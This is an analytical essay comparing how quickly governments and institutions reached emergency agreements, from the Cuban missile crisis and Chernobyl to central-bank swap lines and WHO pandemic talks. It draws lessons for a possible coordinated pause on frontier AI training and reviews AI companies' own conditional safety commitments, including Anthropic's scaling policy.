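On 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy's advisers told him that American spy planes had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He spent six days deciding in secret how to respond, then announced a naval blockade. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. The two men could agree quickly, partly because each could carry out his side of the bargain by giving orders. Even so, one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Washington in readable form.

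The deal did not settle which weapons the Soviets had to remove. Kennedy had demanded the removal of "offensive weapons", and the two sides disagreed about whether that included Soviet bombers. Kennedy kept the blockade in place until 20 November, when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the bombers too. Agreeing on the definition took 23 days, after six days of bargaining over the crisis itself. AI developers who agreed in a week to stop "frontier training" could easily spend the next month arguing about what the phrase covers. The delay would do less harm if all of them had already stopped training, just as the blockade stayed in force during the argument about the bombers.

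Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, had no part in the talks and refused to let UN inspectors into the country. The two superpowers instead had Soviet ships uncover the missiles on deck, where American planes could see them. Castro's refusal blocked one kind of verification but not the agreement, because another kind was available. An AI agreement may have no such substitute, because training runs can't be counted from the air.

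The hotline was a very modest standing procedure. Only two governments had to agree, the equipment was simple and neither government lost anything by it, but it still took eight months. If AI companies and governments start setting up such a channel only after the alarm, it may not be ready before a short window closes.

The response to Chernobyl is more encouraging, because many more states took part. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union waited nearly three days to disclose it. On 21 May, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power, decided to convene experts. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 states drafted two conventions, one on early warning and one on emergency aid, between 21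 July and 15 August. Governments adopted both on 26 September, and fifty countries signed immediately.

The negotiators reached agreement quickly partly by leaving out contentious issues. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported that the conference did not adopt proposals to cover nuclear weapons and smaller accidents, and referred them to the IAEA's board for later discussion. A country must give warning only if radiation is likely to cross a border and affect another state's safety, and it can ask for its information to stay confidential. IAEA director general Hans Blix called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today". Western Europe's compensation claims, which ran to hundreds of millions of dollars, remained unsettled.

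The convention also gives no independent body the job of deciding during an accident whether a country must report it. The head of the Soviet delegation said his country had reported Chernobyl late because officials did not at first understand that the contamination would cross the border. Under the convention, officials who made the same mistake would have had no duty to report. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, yet no country reported a release when a cloud of radioactive ruthenium drifted across Europe in 2017. Later studies traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia denied that any accident had happened.

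The European rescue fund also took months to start working after governments agreed on it. By May 2010, investors had begun to doubt that several heavily indebted euro countries could repay their loans. Leaders met in Brussels on Friday 7 May and told their finance ministers to produce a plan before the markets reopened. The ministers met on Sunday afternoon and agreed at about two in the morning, as trading began in Tokyo. But the new fund could not lend until August. In the meantime, the European Central Bank bought government bonds, which it could do on its own authority and began doing that Monday. AI companies that agreed on a halt before inspectors were ready would also need a temporary measure until they were.

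### A pandemic agreement with its hardest part postponed

WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and its members took another 22 months to decide to negotiate a treaty. WHO's *Outcome of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Body* gives the original deadline as the May 2024 World Health Assembly, the organisation's annual meeting. The Assembly adopted the agreement by consensus a year late, on 20 May 2025, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, reported that a committee had approved it the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The United States had left the talks in January 2025.

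The members reached agreement only by postponing the question that divided them most. Countries where a new disease appears are supposed to share samples and genetic sequences quickly, and in return they want a share of the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from this material. An annex will set the terms. Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’* reported that the Assembly was supposed to approve the annex in May 2026, but the negotiators asked for more time. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reported that, after two more weeks of talks in November, they were aiming for May 2027. If they meet that date, the whole negotiation will have taken almost five and a half years.

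Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, describes the positions in November. African countries insist that sharing pathogens and sharing benefits must have equal weight. They propose that samples and data stay in the country or region of origin, and that manufacturers sign a benefit-sharing contract before getting access. One objection is that manufacturers may obtain the sequences anyway. Pakistan's delegate replied that finding data somewhere is not the same as having lawful, timely and traceable access to it.

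This is the kind of dispute in which Fearon's model predicts long delay, because the terms would apply to every future pandemic and each side loses little by waiting another few months. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that some delegations at the September round saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. (Ramakrishnan writes for Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries.) The delegates were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Alaga and Schuett's scheme for AI has the same kind of gap, since it does not define a "similar" model.

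The annex also shows a risk of off-the-shelf agreements. Chatham House suggests drafting the text early and leaving burden-sharing to be settled when governments approve it. WHO's members wrote most of a treaty in roughly this way, and the part they postponed is now delaying the rest. Their incentive to settle was presumably strongest during the last pandemic, yet they did not begin negotiating until near the end of its second year. A new pandemic might still push them to settle that part within weeks.

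Chatham House considers large consensus-based forums too slow for an emergency response to AI. It expects them to supply common language and agreed red lines, which officials can use in private channels during a crisis. The Cuban settlement fits this view, since the president's brother made the secret promise about the missiles in Turkey to the Soviet ambassador in a private meeting.

### How long agreements take without an emergency

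States have negotiated so many trade agreements that researchers can measure what slows the talks down. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, examined 88 regional agreements from 1988 to 2009, which took 28 months on average to negotiate. Their estimates imply that the rate at which talks conclude falls by about 36 percent when the number of parties doubles, and by half when the parties come from different regions of the world.

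The worldwide trade rounds also tended to take longer when more parties took part, though the pattern is less regular. In 1947, 23 participants finished in 6 months, while the 123 in the round that ended in 1994 took 91. But 38 participants needed only 7 months in 1950 and 1951, while 26 needed 22 months a decade later, so the number of parties isn't the only factor in how long a round takes.

How much of an agreement is new also affects the speed of negotiation, at least for democracies. Lechner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Seal the Deal?*, studied 198 trade negotiations since 1990 and found that democracies generally finish faster than autocracies. This advantage weakens when an agreement goes beyond what a country has accepted before, and democratic leaders become reluctant once it does so on about 19 percent of the country's established terms. A treaty limiting AI training would be entirely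 new to its signatories.

Two studies cover more than trade agreements. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, analysed 168 agreements and found that when an international organisation makes the first proposal, talks take longer on security but less time on other subjects. This might be a reason for the United States and China to negotiate directly rather than start from a UN draft, but the security talks may also take longer because states bring their hardest disputes to international organisations. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, found that agreements with no end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones.

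Their result fits the theory that a shorter term leaves less to fight over, although permanent agreements may simply deal with more important matters. The euro countries' experience also fits the theory. They created the 2010 fund over a weekend and limited it to three years. Its permanent successor did not open until October 2012, 29 months later.

### Talks that leave no record

Most studies of how long negotiations take, including Moser and Rose's, count only signed agreements. Konken (2021), in *Choosing not to conclude*, searched press releases, leaked cables and archived websites for every attempt by the United States or Canada to negotiate a preferential trade agreement between 1980 and 2020. Of those attempts, 46 percent ended without a treaty. The median time to negotiate an agreement was 18 months. If that median covers only the successful talks, about 27 percent of all attempts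 produced an agreement within 18 months.

Konken and Lee (2021), in *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations?*, found that about half of trade negotiations failed, but only a third of investment treaty negotiations, which cover fewer subjects. This gives some support for asking a narrow question. Both papers also link failure to changes of leadership, and Konken adds that leaders tolerate failure more easily when they can live without a deal. Leaders should find failure harder to tolerate in an AI emergency, so the failure rate for trade negotiations may be too pessimistic a guide.

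Even these records cover only cases where two governments started talking. Lechner and Wüthrich found that large differences between countries' preferred terms made negotiations less likely to begin, but did not prolong them. The records therefore probably omit many of the cases where governments were furthest apart. The US and China might never open formal talks on AI, in which case their failure to agree would not be recorded as a failed negotiation.

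Famous crises are an even less representative sample. Historians can study only nuclear crises that ended without nuclear war, and a few accidents in October 1962 could have made the Cuban crisis end in one. Lehman is famous because its failure did enormous damage, but most failed talks attract little attention. Few people would remember the fund's own failed search for capital in September 1998 if the banks had not stepped in afterwards. Some successes also go unnoticed, because settling a problem early may prevent a crisis.

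Many fast agreements also built on earlier work. In 1984 the IAEA had published guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents, which the Soviet Union had helped to draft, and experts based the 1986 Chernobyl convention on them. The convention therefore took at least two years if we count that earlier work. European governments had agreed on joint loans to Greece a week before they created the larger fund, and American officials had discussed a direct link to Moscow before the Cuban crisis.

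Earlier work does not guarantee a quick agreement, however. In 2011, WHO's members adopted an arrangement for sharing influenza viruses and the resulting benefits, yet they are still arguing about the annex. Old texts probably save the most time when the new dispute is technical. If the parties disagree about who should pay, they can reopen that argument regardless of the old text.

### Weeks, months and years

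The window for coordinating on AI starts when the emergency is recognised, so the time from the first alarm to agreement matters more than the length of the formal talks. In the cases that ended in agreement, the first alarms were the photographs of Cuba, the hedge fund's letter to its investors, the explosion at Chernobyl, Greece's admission in October 2009 that its deficit was far larger than reported, and WHO's declaration of an emergency.

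| Case | From first alarm to agreement | From start of talks to agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis | 12 days | 6 days |
| Long-Term Capital Management | 3 weeks | A day and a half |
| Early notification convention | 5 months | 4 months |
| European rescue fund | About 7 months | Under 3 days |
| Hotline | 8 months | Nearly 8 months |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | More than 5 years | Almost 3½ years |

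Only the Cuban settlement and the hedge-fund rescue would have fit within the five weeks of the hypothetical case. The early notification convention would have fit within a six-month window, but with only one month left for it to be useful. The European fund and the hotline would have fit within a two-year window. The WHO agreement would have taken too long for all three windows.

The odds look lower when estimated from the trade figures. Suppose that talks which succeed take 28 months on average, that agreement is equally likely in any month, and that 46 percent of attempts fail. The chance of a deal is then about 2 percent within five weeks, 10 percent within six months and 31 percent within two years. The inputs come from different sets of negotiations, in which almost nobody faced an emergency, so these estimates are closer to a lower bound than a forecast. They may still be a fair guide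 to the odds of a broad AI treaty if the two governments do not share a sense of alarm.

In the two financial rescues that succeeded, most of the time passed before anyone began negotiating the deal that worked. The hedge fund's partners spent almost three weeks looking for money, and its creditors then reached a deal in a day and a half. European governments had seven months of warning about Greece and created the general fund in one weekend. Wall Street similarly had six months between the collapses of Bear Stearns and Lehman. A procedure that brought the parties together within 48 hours could save far more time than one that made them bargain faster.

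Meeting earlier would have helped less if the parties agreed only because disaster was hours away. Bankers who met three weeks earlier might have spent those weeks waiting for another firm to buy the fund. But they would at least have learned how large the fund's positions were. In 2008, an earlier meeting would have given Barclays time to ask its shareholders for approval.

Every agreement that the parties reached within a week consisted mainly of steps they could take on their own authority, such as paying a fixed sum, giving a guarantee or withdrawing missiles. A 30-day halt on training runs above a stated size might be simple enough to agree on that quickly. None of these cases is a precedent for negotiating shared inspections, compensation and the conditions for lifting a halt nearly that fast.

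## How agreements made in advance performed when they were needed

Parties who agree in advance on inspections and the conditions for lifting a halt don't have to negotiate them in a week. But the agreement still has to take effect in time and suit the crisis that occurs, and the parties have to keep it even when doing so hurts their interests. Emergencies have tested a few agreements and plans made in advance, and the results varied widely.

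### Pandemic insurance that paid late

Donors were slow to raise money during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, so the World Bank created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to get money to the poorest countries quickly. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) describes a cash window, which paid out when a committee of donors approved a request, and an insurance window, which paid out if an outbreak met a list of conditions. The insurance window offered up to $425 million from July 2017. Much of the insurance came from investors who bought bonds and would lose some or all of their money if the insurance paid out.

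For a coronavirus, the main conditions were:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- There had been at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in developing countries.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Confirmed cases made up more than 20 percent of all reported cases.
- Cases in developing countries were growing exponentially.

According to Artemis, a trade publication that covers this kind of insurance, COVID-19 had far exceeded the thresholds for cases and deaths when the 12 weeks ended. The growth condition then took another week to meet and more than two weeks to confirm, because the company calculating it also needed data from the following week.

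| Step | Date in 2020 | Days after WHO declared an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 weeks ended | 23 March | 53 |
| Growth first met the condition | 31 March | 61 |
| The calculating company dated its report | 16 April | 77 |
| The steering body divided the money among countries | 27 April | 88 |
| The last of the money had been transferred | 30 September | 244 |

According to the World Bank, the world's poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62 percent of the global total, when COVID-19 met the conditions. By that measure the insurance triggered early. But the World Bank's *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More than 60 Low-Income Countries* (2020) puts the count at 35,195 by 24 April, more than seven times as many, and no country had yet received any of the money. The facility was also meant to help stop outbreaks from becoming pandemics, but WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic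 on 11 March, before the 12 weeks were up.

The insurance paid out $195.84 million, the most it allowed for a coronavirus, or an average of about $3 million for each of 64 countries. *Consider inequality* reports that the World Bank also put together a fast-track package of $1.9 billion and approved it on 2 April. This improvised response was almost ten times as large and came more than three weeks before the steering body divided the insurance money.

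The conditions were rigid because investors were unlikely to buy a bond if the World Bank could decide for itself when they lost their money. They needed numbers that an outsider could check, which also made the promise easy to enforce. About two thirds of the coronavirus cover came from bonds, whose buyers had handed over their money in 2017 and could not refuse to pay in 2020.

The facility's cash window, which a committee controlled, provided $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and 2019, and transferred money within days of the committee's approval. The insurance paid nothing for the larger outbreak, which killed more than 2,000 people, because too few of them died outside Congo. According to *Consider inequality*, only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the insurance criteria. The World Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired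 in July 2020.

An AI trigger could fail in the same way. If an agreement took effect only after a model passed a test in two successive quarters, for example, waiting for the second result might use up half of a six-month window.

### The mobilisation plans of 1914

The European powers entered the summer of 1914 with detailed plans for mobilising their armies. France and Russia had also agreed, in their military convention of the 1890s, that if Germany or one of its allies mobilised, both would mobilise all their forces at once, without consulting each other first. The convention had no terms for standing the armies down.

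Germany expected to fight both France and Russia. Its general staff planned to send seven of its eight armies west, defeat France in about six weeks and then turn on Russia, which would need longer to mobilise. The plan required German troops to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days, so Germany could not mobilise and then wait while diplomats talked. The staff had stopped updating its alternative plan, for a campaign mainly against Russia, in 1913.

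Russia had no workable plan for mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone. On 29 July Tsar Nicholas II replaced an order for general mobilisation with a partial one. The next day his foreign minister and generals persuaded him to restore the general order, partly because a partial mobilisation would disrupt a later general one. Germany mobilised on 1 August. That evening a telegram from London suggested, wrongly, that Britain might keep France out of the war, so Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted to send the whole army east. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men.

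Historians disagree about how far the plans forced events. A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that railway schedules led governments into a war they had not meant to start. Marc Trachtenberg argued in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* that political leaders knew mobilising meant war when they made their decisions. Fritz Fischer put most of the blame on German ambitions, which would make the timetables secondary.

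Leaders could override the plans to some extent. The Kaiser halted the advance into Luxembourg for several hours that evening, and France kept its troops about ten kilometres behind the border. A German railway general later argued in a book that he could have moved four armies east by mid-August. Taylor's version therefore seems too strong. But even leaders who knew what they were doing could choose only among the options their staffs had prepared, and the German staff had prepared only one.

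The plans took effect on time, but they suited only one kind of war. Governments also found reasons not to honor their alliances. Italy had been allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary since 1882, but it declared itself neutral, arguing that the alliance was defensive. It joined the other side in 1915.

If an AI agreement allowed only a complete halt or no restriction, governments would face a similarly poor choice. However, restarting a training run is far easier than withdrawing an army from Belgium.

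### Dollars on request

Banks outside the United States borrow and lend large sums in dollars, but only the Federal Reserve (the Fed) can create dollars in the quantities they need in a panic. A swap line lets a foreign central bank exchange its own currency for dollars and lend the dollars to banks in its country. The two central banks swap the money back at the original exchange rate, usually within three months. The Fed takes very little risk, because the foreign central bank has to repay it even if the commercial banks default.

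Dollar markets came under severe strain on 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas suspended withdrawals from three of its funds. Seventeen weeks later, the Fed approved its first swap line of the crisis, $20 billion for the European Central Bank (ECB). Sheets, Truman and Lowery (2018), who were all senior officials at the Fed or the Treasury during the crisis, describe the doubts about swap lines in *The Federal Reserve's Swap Lines*. Some people thought that foreign central banks should use their own dollar reserves first, that help would make them careless, or that a new facility would alarm the markets. The ECB preferred to present the dollar shortage as an American problem.

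Once the lines existed, the Fed could extend them quickly. After Lehman's bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, the Fed added the central banks of Japan, Britain and Canada on 18 September and four more on 24 September. In mid-October it removed the limits on the four largest lines. The amount outstanding rose from $62 billion in mid-September to $500 billion by the end of October.

The swap lines expired in February 2010, and the Fed revived five of them three months later when the European debt crisis worsened, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Swap Lines*. In October 2013 the Fed and its five partners made them permanent. The Federal Reserve's *Frequently asked questions* explains that this removed uncertainty about whether and when they would renew the lines.

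The next severe test came in March 2020. *The Fed's Central Bank Swap Lines and FIMA Repo Facility* (Choi, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) gives the figures for that year and the peak amounts for both crises.

| | 2007–2008 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the strain | 9 August 2007 | End of February |
| First action on the swap lines | 6 December 2007 | 15 March |
| Delay | 17 weeks | About two weeks |
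| From the first action until 14 central banks had lines | Almost 11 months | 4 days |
| Peak amount outstanding | $598 billion | $449 billion |

The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of permanent lines. In 2007 the trouble built up gradually and officials disagreed about how serious it was, whereas by mid-March 2020 it was obvious. The Fed had also acted within three days of Lehman's collapse, when every line was still temporary. Nine of the 14 lines in 2020 were temporary ones that the Fed brought back for central banks it had worked with in 2008. Having a contract that both sides had already used may have saved more time than making it permanent.

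Making some lines permanent may still have helped. *The Fed's International Dollar Liquidity Facilities* (Goldberg and Ravazzolo, 2021) found that during the worst weeks of 2020, borrowing dollars became less expensive, on average, in currencies with permanent lines than in those with temporary ones. But the permanent lines cover major currencies such as the euro and the pound, so the two groups differ in other ways.

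The terms fit the 2020 crisis well, partly because central bankers kept changing them. On 15 March they cut the price and added 84-day loans. Five days later, in *Coordinated central bank action* (2020), they announced that they would offer seven-day loans daily instead of weekly. Even so, Choi and colleagues report that three-month borrowing stayed expensive for some time. Banks seem to have met their own needs before lending to investment funds and companies, which had no access to the central banks' dollars. On 31 March the Fed added a facility that let central banks without swap lines borrow dollars against their US government bonds.

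According to the Federal Reserve's *Central Bank Liquidity Swap Lines*, central banks completed every transaction under the lines of 2007 to 2010 in full. But the permanent lines are closer to a standing procedure than to a binding commitment, because each central bank can still refuse any request. The Fed has lent freely because a dollar shortage abroad also hurts the American economy, whereas an AI developer that honours a halt may give up billions of dollars and its lead over competitors.

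The Fed also had discretion to refuse requests, and *Bankers' Trust*, a book based partly on interviews with central bankers, lists seven countries it turned down during the 2008 crisis, including India, Indonesia and Iceland. American banks had far more at stake in India than in several countries that did get a swap line. The book attributes some of these choices to personal trust between governors, who often agreed informally by telephone before asking their own institutions. Central bankers may overstate how much their friendships mattered, but they did already know whom to call. If a similar group of leading AI companies and governments decided who could join a halt, and on what terms, the countries outside it would have good reason to object.

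### Vaccine promises that no pandemic has tested

Around the beginning of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending WHO samples of H5N1 bird flu. Companies in rich countries could use the samples to make vaccines that Indonesia might not be able to afford or obtain. WHO's members spent about four years settling the dispute and adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Countries agreed to share flu viruses that might cause a pandemic, and manufacturers that receive them sign contracts with WHO in advance. Under the standard terms, a vaccine maker can promise to give WHO at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, or to reserve that share at an affordable price.

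Flu-vaccine makers and other companies that use WHO's laboratory network also contribute a combined $28 million or so a year to its running costs and to preparedness. This part of the framework has worked for more than a decade, but no flu pandemic has yet tested the promise of vaccine. WHO's members already had this agreement on sharing viruses and vaccines when COVID-19 arrived, but it didn't apply because it covers only influenza.

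Governments have delayed their own manufacturers' deliveries of other vaccines to foreign buyers. During the 2009 flu pandemic, Australia had a domestic manufacturer supply Australians before it filled an American order. In 2021 India restricted exports of COVID-19 vaccine, and the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker by volume, fell far behind on the doses it had agreed to supply to COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines. WHO's influenza contracts are with manufacturers, not their governments, so governments could delay those deliveries too. A contract among AI developers to pause together could fail in the same way if one of their governments ordered its company to continue.

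### NATO's loose promise

Drafters can reduce the risk that an agreement won't fit the crisis by making few specific promises. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, the allies regard an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. Each must then help by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". The American negotiators needed this discretion because the Senate would not have accepted a treaty that took the country to war automatically.

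The NATO allies have invoked Article 5 once. On 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington, they agreed that it would apply if the attacks had been directed from abroad. On 2 October, after American officials had presented their evidence, the allies confirmed that it applied. Two days later they agreed to eight measures that the United States had requested, such as sharing more intelligence and opening ports and airspace. NATO radar planes began patrolling the United States on 9 October and stayed until May 2002.

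The drafters had mainly been thinking of a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but the clause also covered European help for the United States against a terrorist group. More precise wording might not have covered that. But the clause settled very little about what anyone would do. When the United States began its campaign in Afghanistan on 7 October, it worked mostly with allies it chose itself and outside NATO's command. Every ally supported the decision, and many sent aircraft, ships or crews. Each ally decided for itself what was necessary, so it is hard to say what would have counted as breaking the promise.

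The allies also backed Article 5 with extensive military preparations. After the Korean War began in 1950, they built a joint command and stationed large forces in Europe, and they have held exercises ever since. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down if others verifiably did so too. That statement is about as loosely worded as Article 5, but the AI companies have no joint command or shared means of checking on each other.

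How the allies decided may be more useful to AI developers than the wording of the clause. They reached a provisional decision within about a day and considered the evidence three weeks later. An AI adjudicator could likewise start a short halt on a provisional finding, then take time to examine the model properly.

### Seven years in a drawer

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. They replaced gases that destroy the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase them down. Chatham House uses this agreement, the Kigali Amendment, as its main precedent for off-the-shelf agreements.

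Micronesia and Mauritius proposed an amendment in 2009. The United States, Canada and Mexico made their own proposal the same year and resubmitted versions of it for years afterwards. India and China, among others, long resisted formal negotiations. The parties agreed in November 2015 to work towards an amendment and adopted one on 15 October 2016, about seven years after the first proposal but only 11 months after the decision to negotiate.

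This case shows readiness more than speed, since there was no emergency and 11 months would be too long for most of the AI windows that forecasters describe. The draft did not settle the main dispute, which was how soon each country had to act. The final version required rich countries to start cutting in 2019, while most developing countries had until 2024 to freeze their use and India and several others had until 2028. The draft probably saved time on definitions and accounting rules. The diplomats could also rely on an existing treaty with annual meetings and a fund for poorer countries. Chatham House notes that informal discussions helped governments explore ideas without committing themselves.

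Another feature of the Montreal Protocol may suit AI better. Once the protocol covers a gas, the parties can tighten its phase-out schedule, by a vote if they cannot reach consensus. The change normally takes effect for all of them after six months, without new ratification. Parties to an AI agreement could update a training limit in a similar way, though six months would be far too slow during a crisis.

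### How often governments give themselves a way out

Governments generally expect that an agreement may stop suiting them. Koremenos drew a random sample of treaties registered with the United Nations, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. In *(Re)discovering the continent*, she reports that the typical agreement has a limited duration. More than 80 percent of the economic agreements are time-limited, compared with just over half of the environmental ones. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) reports that 70 percent of the agreements let a party withdraw and 19 percent have an escape clause. Only 13 agreements, around 6 percent, have neither a time limit nor a withdrawal or escape clause.

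Some fixed-term agreements also provide for renegotiation, which can help when the parties expect their relative strength to change. The 1962 coffee agreement set export quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted the quotas to reflect their dominance at the time, while many African producers were growing fast and wanted room to expand. A limited term let both sides sign, and they negotiated a new agreement in 1968. American and Chinese AI developers might accept a temporary limit for the same reason.

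Many treaties include these exits, but governments seldom use them. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Helfer counts 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, or about 26 a year, from 191 of 5,416 multilateral treaties (3.5 percent). Governments may still have broken some of the other treaties, since a government that dislikes a treaty can ignore it without withdrawing.

Withdrawal clauses usually require six or twelve months' notice. Arms control treaties often require a state to explain why it is leaving, but the state generally judges for itself whether its reasons are good enough. In December 2001, the United States gave six months' notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and nobody could stop it. If the dangerous period in AI development is short, six months' notice might keep a party in the agreement until the danger has passed, provided the party honours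 the notice period.

Escape clauses have not worked quite as the theory about penalties predicts. Governments used the main escape clause in the world trade rules 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They were supposed to compensate the countries they harmed or accept retaliation, but over time both became rare. Trade officials came to rely instead on lists of circumstances that justified an exception, which other countries could challenge before a tribunal. Many human rights treaties similarly let governments suspend some rights in an emergency. Helfer reviews research showing that stable democracies with strong courts are the most likely to do this openly, while autocratic governments tend to commit more violations during emergencies, even of rights that the treaties do not allow them to suspend. So an escape clause in an AI agreement may constrain a government mainly if its own courts and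 voters can hold it to the clause's conditions.

### Why the swap lines did better

The emergency arrangements differed in who decided that they applied, how easily the parties could change them and what it cost to keep them:

| Arrangement | Who decided that it applied | Could the terms change during the crisis? | What it cost to keep the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic insurance | A company applying a fixed formula | No | The investors' money, most of it already paid in |
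| Mobilisation plans | Each government | Barely | War |
| Swap lines | The central banks involved | Yes, within days | Very little |
| Article 5 | All the allies together | Each ally chose its own response | Whatever each ally chose to contribute |

The people who ran the swap lines could use their judgment about when to act, and could correct the terms a few days later if they were wrong. By 2020 the Fed and its partners had also opened the lines, used them heavily, let them expire and revived them, so they had working contracts and staff who knew the procedure. By contrast, the World Bank's insurance had never paid out before COVID-19, and Germany could try out its war plan only by going to war.

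Each use of a swap line was also small and reversible. If the Fed lent dollars that turned out not to be needed, it got them back within weeks, with interest. A 30-day halt is somewhat similar, since a false alarm would delay the developers by a month. An adjudicator would probably hesitate much longer before imposing a halt with no end date, because the delay from a false alarm would have no set limit.

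Discretion is less attractive when the people who hold it would rather not act. The Fed wanted to lend, so its right to refuse did little harm to its main partners. If AI developers had the same right, the leader could refuse to halt whenever its lead was large. An arrangement closer to the pandemic insurance might work better. Developers would pay deposits in advance, and an outsider would decide whether they forfeited them. The World Bank made the mistake of giving the outsider a formula that took 11 weeks from the declaration of an emergency to produce an answer. An equally independent panel with some freedom to judge could have decided sooner.

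Of these cases, 1914 is the only one in which restraint meant letting a rival get ahead, as a halt might for a leading AI developer. On 30 July, the Russian generals argued that waiting was too risky, and the Tsar gave in.

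## What AI companies' own conditional commitments did as thresholds approached

Leading AI developers have also promised restraint that could let a rival get ahead, and by 2025 their models were approaching the conditions attached to those promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a policy stating what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. The original 16 had to publish theirs by the next summit, in February 2025. Each company also promised that, in the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model at all if its safeguards could not keep the risk low enough. Each would judge for itself whether it had reached that point.

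### What twelve companies put in writing

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. It used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave quotations and reasons for every score. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. A policy that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

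Their standard for halting development is close to the Seoul promise. A company that cannot achieve the safeguards its own threshold requires should commit to pausing development or deployment until it can. Most companies instead wrote that they "may consider" such steps or would take them "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and most scored near zero on committing to look for unidentified dangers.

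These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and they accept that a young industry will score badly against one with decades of practice. But a rival deciding whether to slow down has little evidence besides these documents, and it could not predict from most of them what the other company would do.

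None of the twelve companies was Chinese. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed separate safety commitments in December 2024. The pledges it describes cover testing models and fixing problems but set no threshold at which a company would stop.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

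Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, and it had the highest score in the SaferAI assessment. So if early promises hold anywhere in the industry, they should hold at Anthropic. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

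Anthropic says its promise changed what it did. To meet the third level, it developed filters that block requests and answers related to chemical and biological weapons, and it began using the full set of safeguards in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2026).

The trigger worked less well. The new models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not show whether they were dangerous. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and its results were ambiguous too. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials end.

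Anthropic therefore introduced the safeguards for its Claude Opus 4 model without establishing that the model had crossed the threshold, saying only that it could not rule this out. OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as highly capable in biology although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. This is roughly how Holden Karnofsky's buffer was supposed to work. But the precautions in these cases were adding filters and tightening security, which Anthropic could do without undue burden. A company that had to stop training whenever it could not rule out danger would have a much stronger reason to dispute the evidence.

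The ambiguity also undermined a second purpose of the thresholds. Anthropic had hoped to use the crossing of a threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty weakened its case.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contained the general promise to pause. Besides the ambiguous thresholds, its reasons were that governments, especially the US federal government, had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the higher levels alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

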